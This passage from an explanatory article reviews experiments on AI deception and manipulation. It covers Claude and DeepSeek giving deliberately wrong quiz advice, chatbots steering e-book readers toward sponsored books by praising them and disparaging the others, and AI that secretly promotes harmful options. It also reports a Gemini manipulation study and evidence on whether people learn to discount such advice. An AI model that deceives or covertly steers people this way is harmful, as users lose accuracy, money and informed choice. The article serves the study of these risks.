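When Claude deceived people, their accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than that of people without an adviser and 27 points lower than with Claude's truthful advice. They lost money as a result. Human advisers earned more when they persuaded someone, but nobody gained when Claude persuaded people.

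The researchers warned the quiz takers that their partner could be an AI and might not be helpful. The quiz takers followed Claude's advice 89% of the time when it was truthful and 46% of the time when it was deceptive.

Since half the advice was deceptive, people could learn nothing from an adviser's choice of answer alone. They could have ignored the advice and done as well as those who took the quiz alone. With human advisers, the gains from honest advice and the losses from deception cancelled out. With Claude and DeepSeek, people did 1.4 and 4.6 points worse than those without an adviser, though the difference for Claude is well within the margin of error.

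Claude may have been more persuasive than people partly because it sounded more certain. It used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and people more often followed advisers who used such words. Its messages were also about five times as long as human advisers' messages, though length predicted success less reliably.

### Steering shoppers

Shopping may have no single right answer, so it's harder to tell whether persuasion has harmed the customer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used a search page and others used a chatbot based on one of five language models. When measuring detection, the researchers counted people who noticed no promotion as having identified nothing.

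| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that hid its attempts to persuade | 40.7% | 9.5% |

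The chatbots rarely made things up outright. They praised sponsored books lavishly, but they also described the other books flatly or added warnings about them, and these last two tactics predicted success better than praise did.

Persuasion changed the choices of about one person in three, compared with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. To test whether persuasion made people value their choices less, Salvi and colleagues let them exchange the book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups.

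This is some evidence against a large loss, but the test is coarse. If the chatbot steered a reader from a book worth $6 to her to one worth $3, she would still keep the book rather than take the dollar, so the test would miss her $3 loss. About two-thirds of participants preferred the dollar, and many of them would probably have taken it whichever book they had chosen. With about 400 people in each group, the test could also easily miss a drop of five percentage points in the share who kept their book.

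The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the same exchange again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. The books had not changed, so people may have exchanged theirs because they concluded that a better one was available or because they resented the manipulation. Outside the experiment, the sponsor and whoever sold the promotion would gain from such steering.

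*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a larger apparent harm in a trial that gave 233 people scenarios about purchases or personal conflicts. Each scenario had one option that the researchers judged best and three that they judged harmful. In personal conflicts, people shifted towards a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with an AI that secretly promoted it, compared with 12.8% with a neutral AI. The gap was also large for purchases, although the abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% while the results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%. The choices were hypothetical, though, and because the neutral AI was a helpful one, the trial didn't measure how people would have done with no AI.

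Researchers have an ethical reason to stop at such substitutes, since they can't justify seriously harming participants. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) explain this limit in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They distinguish harm in the *process*, when an AI tries to bypass someone's reasoning, from harm in the *outcome*, when the person ends up worse off.

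Akbulut and colleagues used, as a proxy for harm, whether people changed their beliefs or made commitments, including commitments of money, after discussing public policy, finance or health with the AI. A change of belief could be for the better or the worse. The comparison group read one-sided information on cards, so the AI's effect was measured relative to biased information. They found that how often the model used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how much it influenced people.

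In several of these experiments, deception had little chance to help its target because the AI's task was to promote a wrong answer or a harmful option. None of them tested a comforting lie, an exaggeration that persuades someone to do something worthwhile, or an AI that bluffs in a negotiation for its user. They can show how much harm deception does when an AI's goal conflicts with a person's interests, but not how often a lie would help its target or the AI's user.

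### Do people learn to discount what an AI tells them?

In the bookshop experiment, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book when a notice said the chatbot would promote some products and those products were labeled, compared with 61.2% without these warnings. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment can't rule out a reduction of about 10 percentage points. After the researchers explained the experiment, people who had seen the labels gave up their books at the same rate as those who hadn't. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labels told people which books had sponsors without making them see the chatbot's arguments as sales talk.

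The procedure that decoded the biased advisers compared many messages with the truth, whereas customers in the bookshop had only one conversation and no such record. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, most people who dealt with a manipulative AI found it helpful (76% to 87%), and only a minority mentioned that it might have hidden motives.

Experience helped more in the quiz. With each question, people became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude when it argued for a wrong answer. At that rate, they would have followed about 53% of its deceptive advice on the first question and 39% on the tenth. People who took the quiz alone chose the wrong answer 30% of the time, so the extra errors among those Claude deceived fell by more than half over the ten questions. People didn't become significantly less likely to follow its truthful advice, so they seem to have become better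 at telling the two kinds of advice apart.

People also became more cautious after catching the AI deceiving them. Liu and colleagues looked at quiz takers who had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Their willingness to follow its later advice was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% without such an experience. The figures for DeepSeek were 57.4% and 67.0%, and there was almost no difference for human advisers. Some of these quiz takers may have been harder to persuade from the start, but that wouldn't easily explain why the pattern appeared only with AI advisers.
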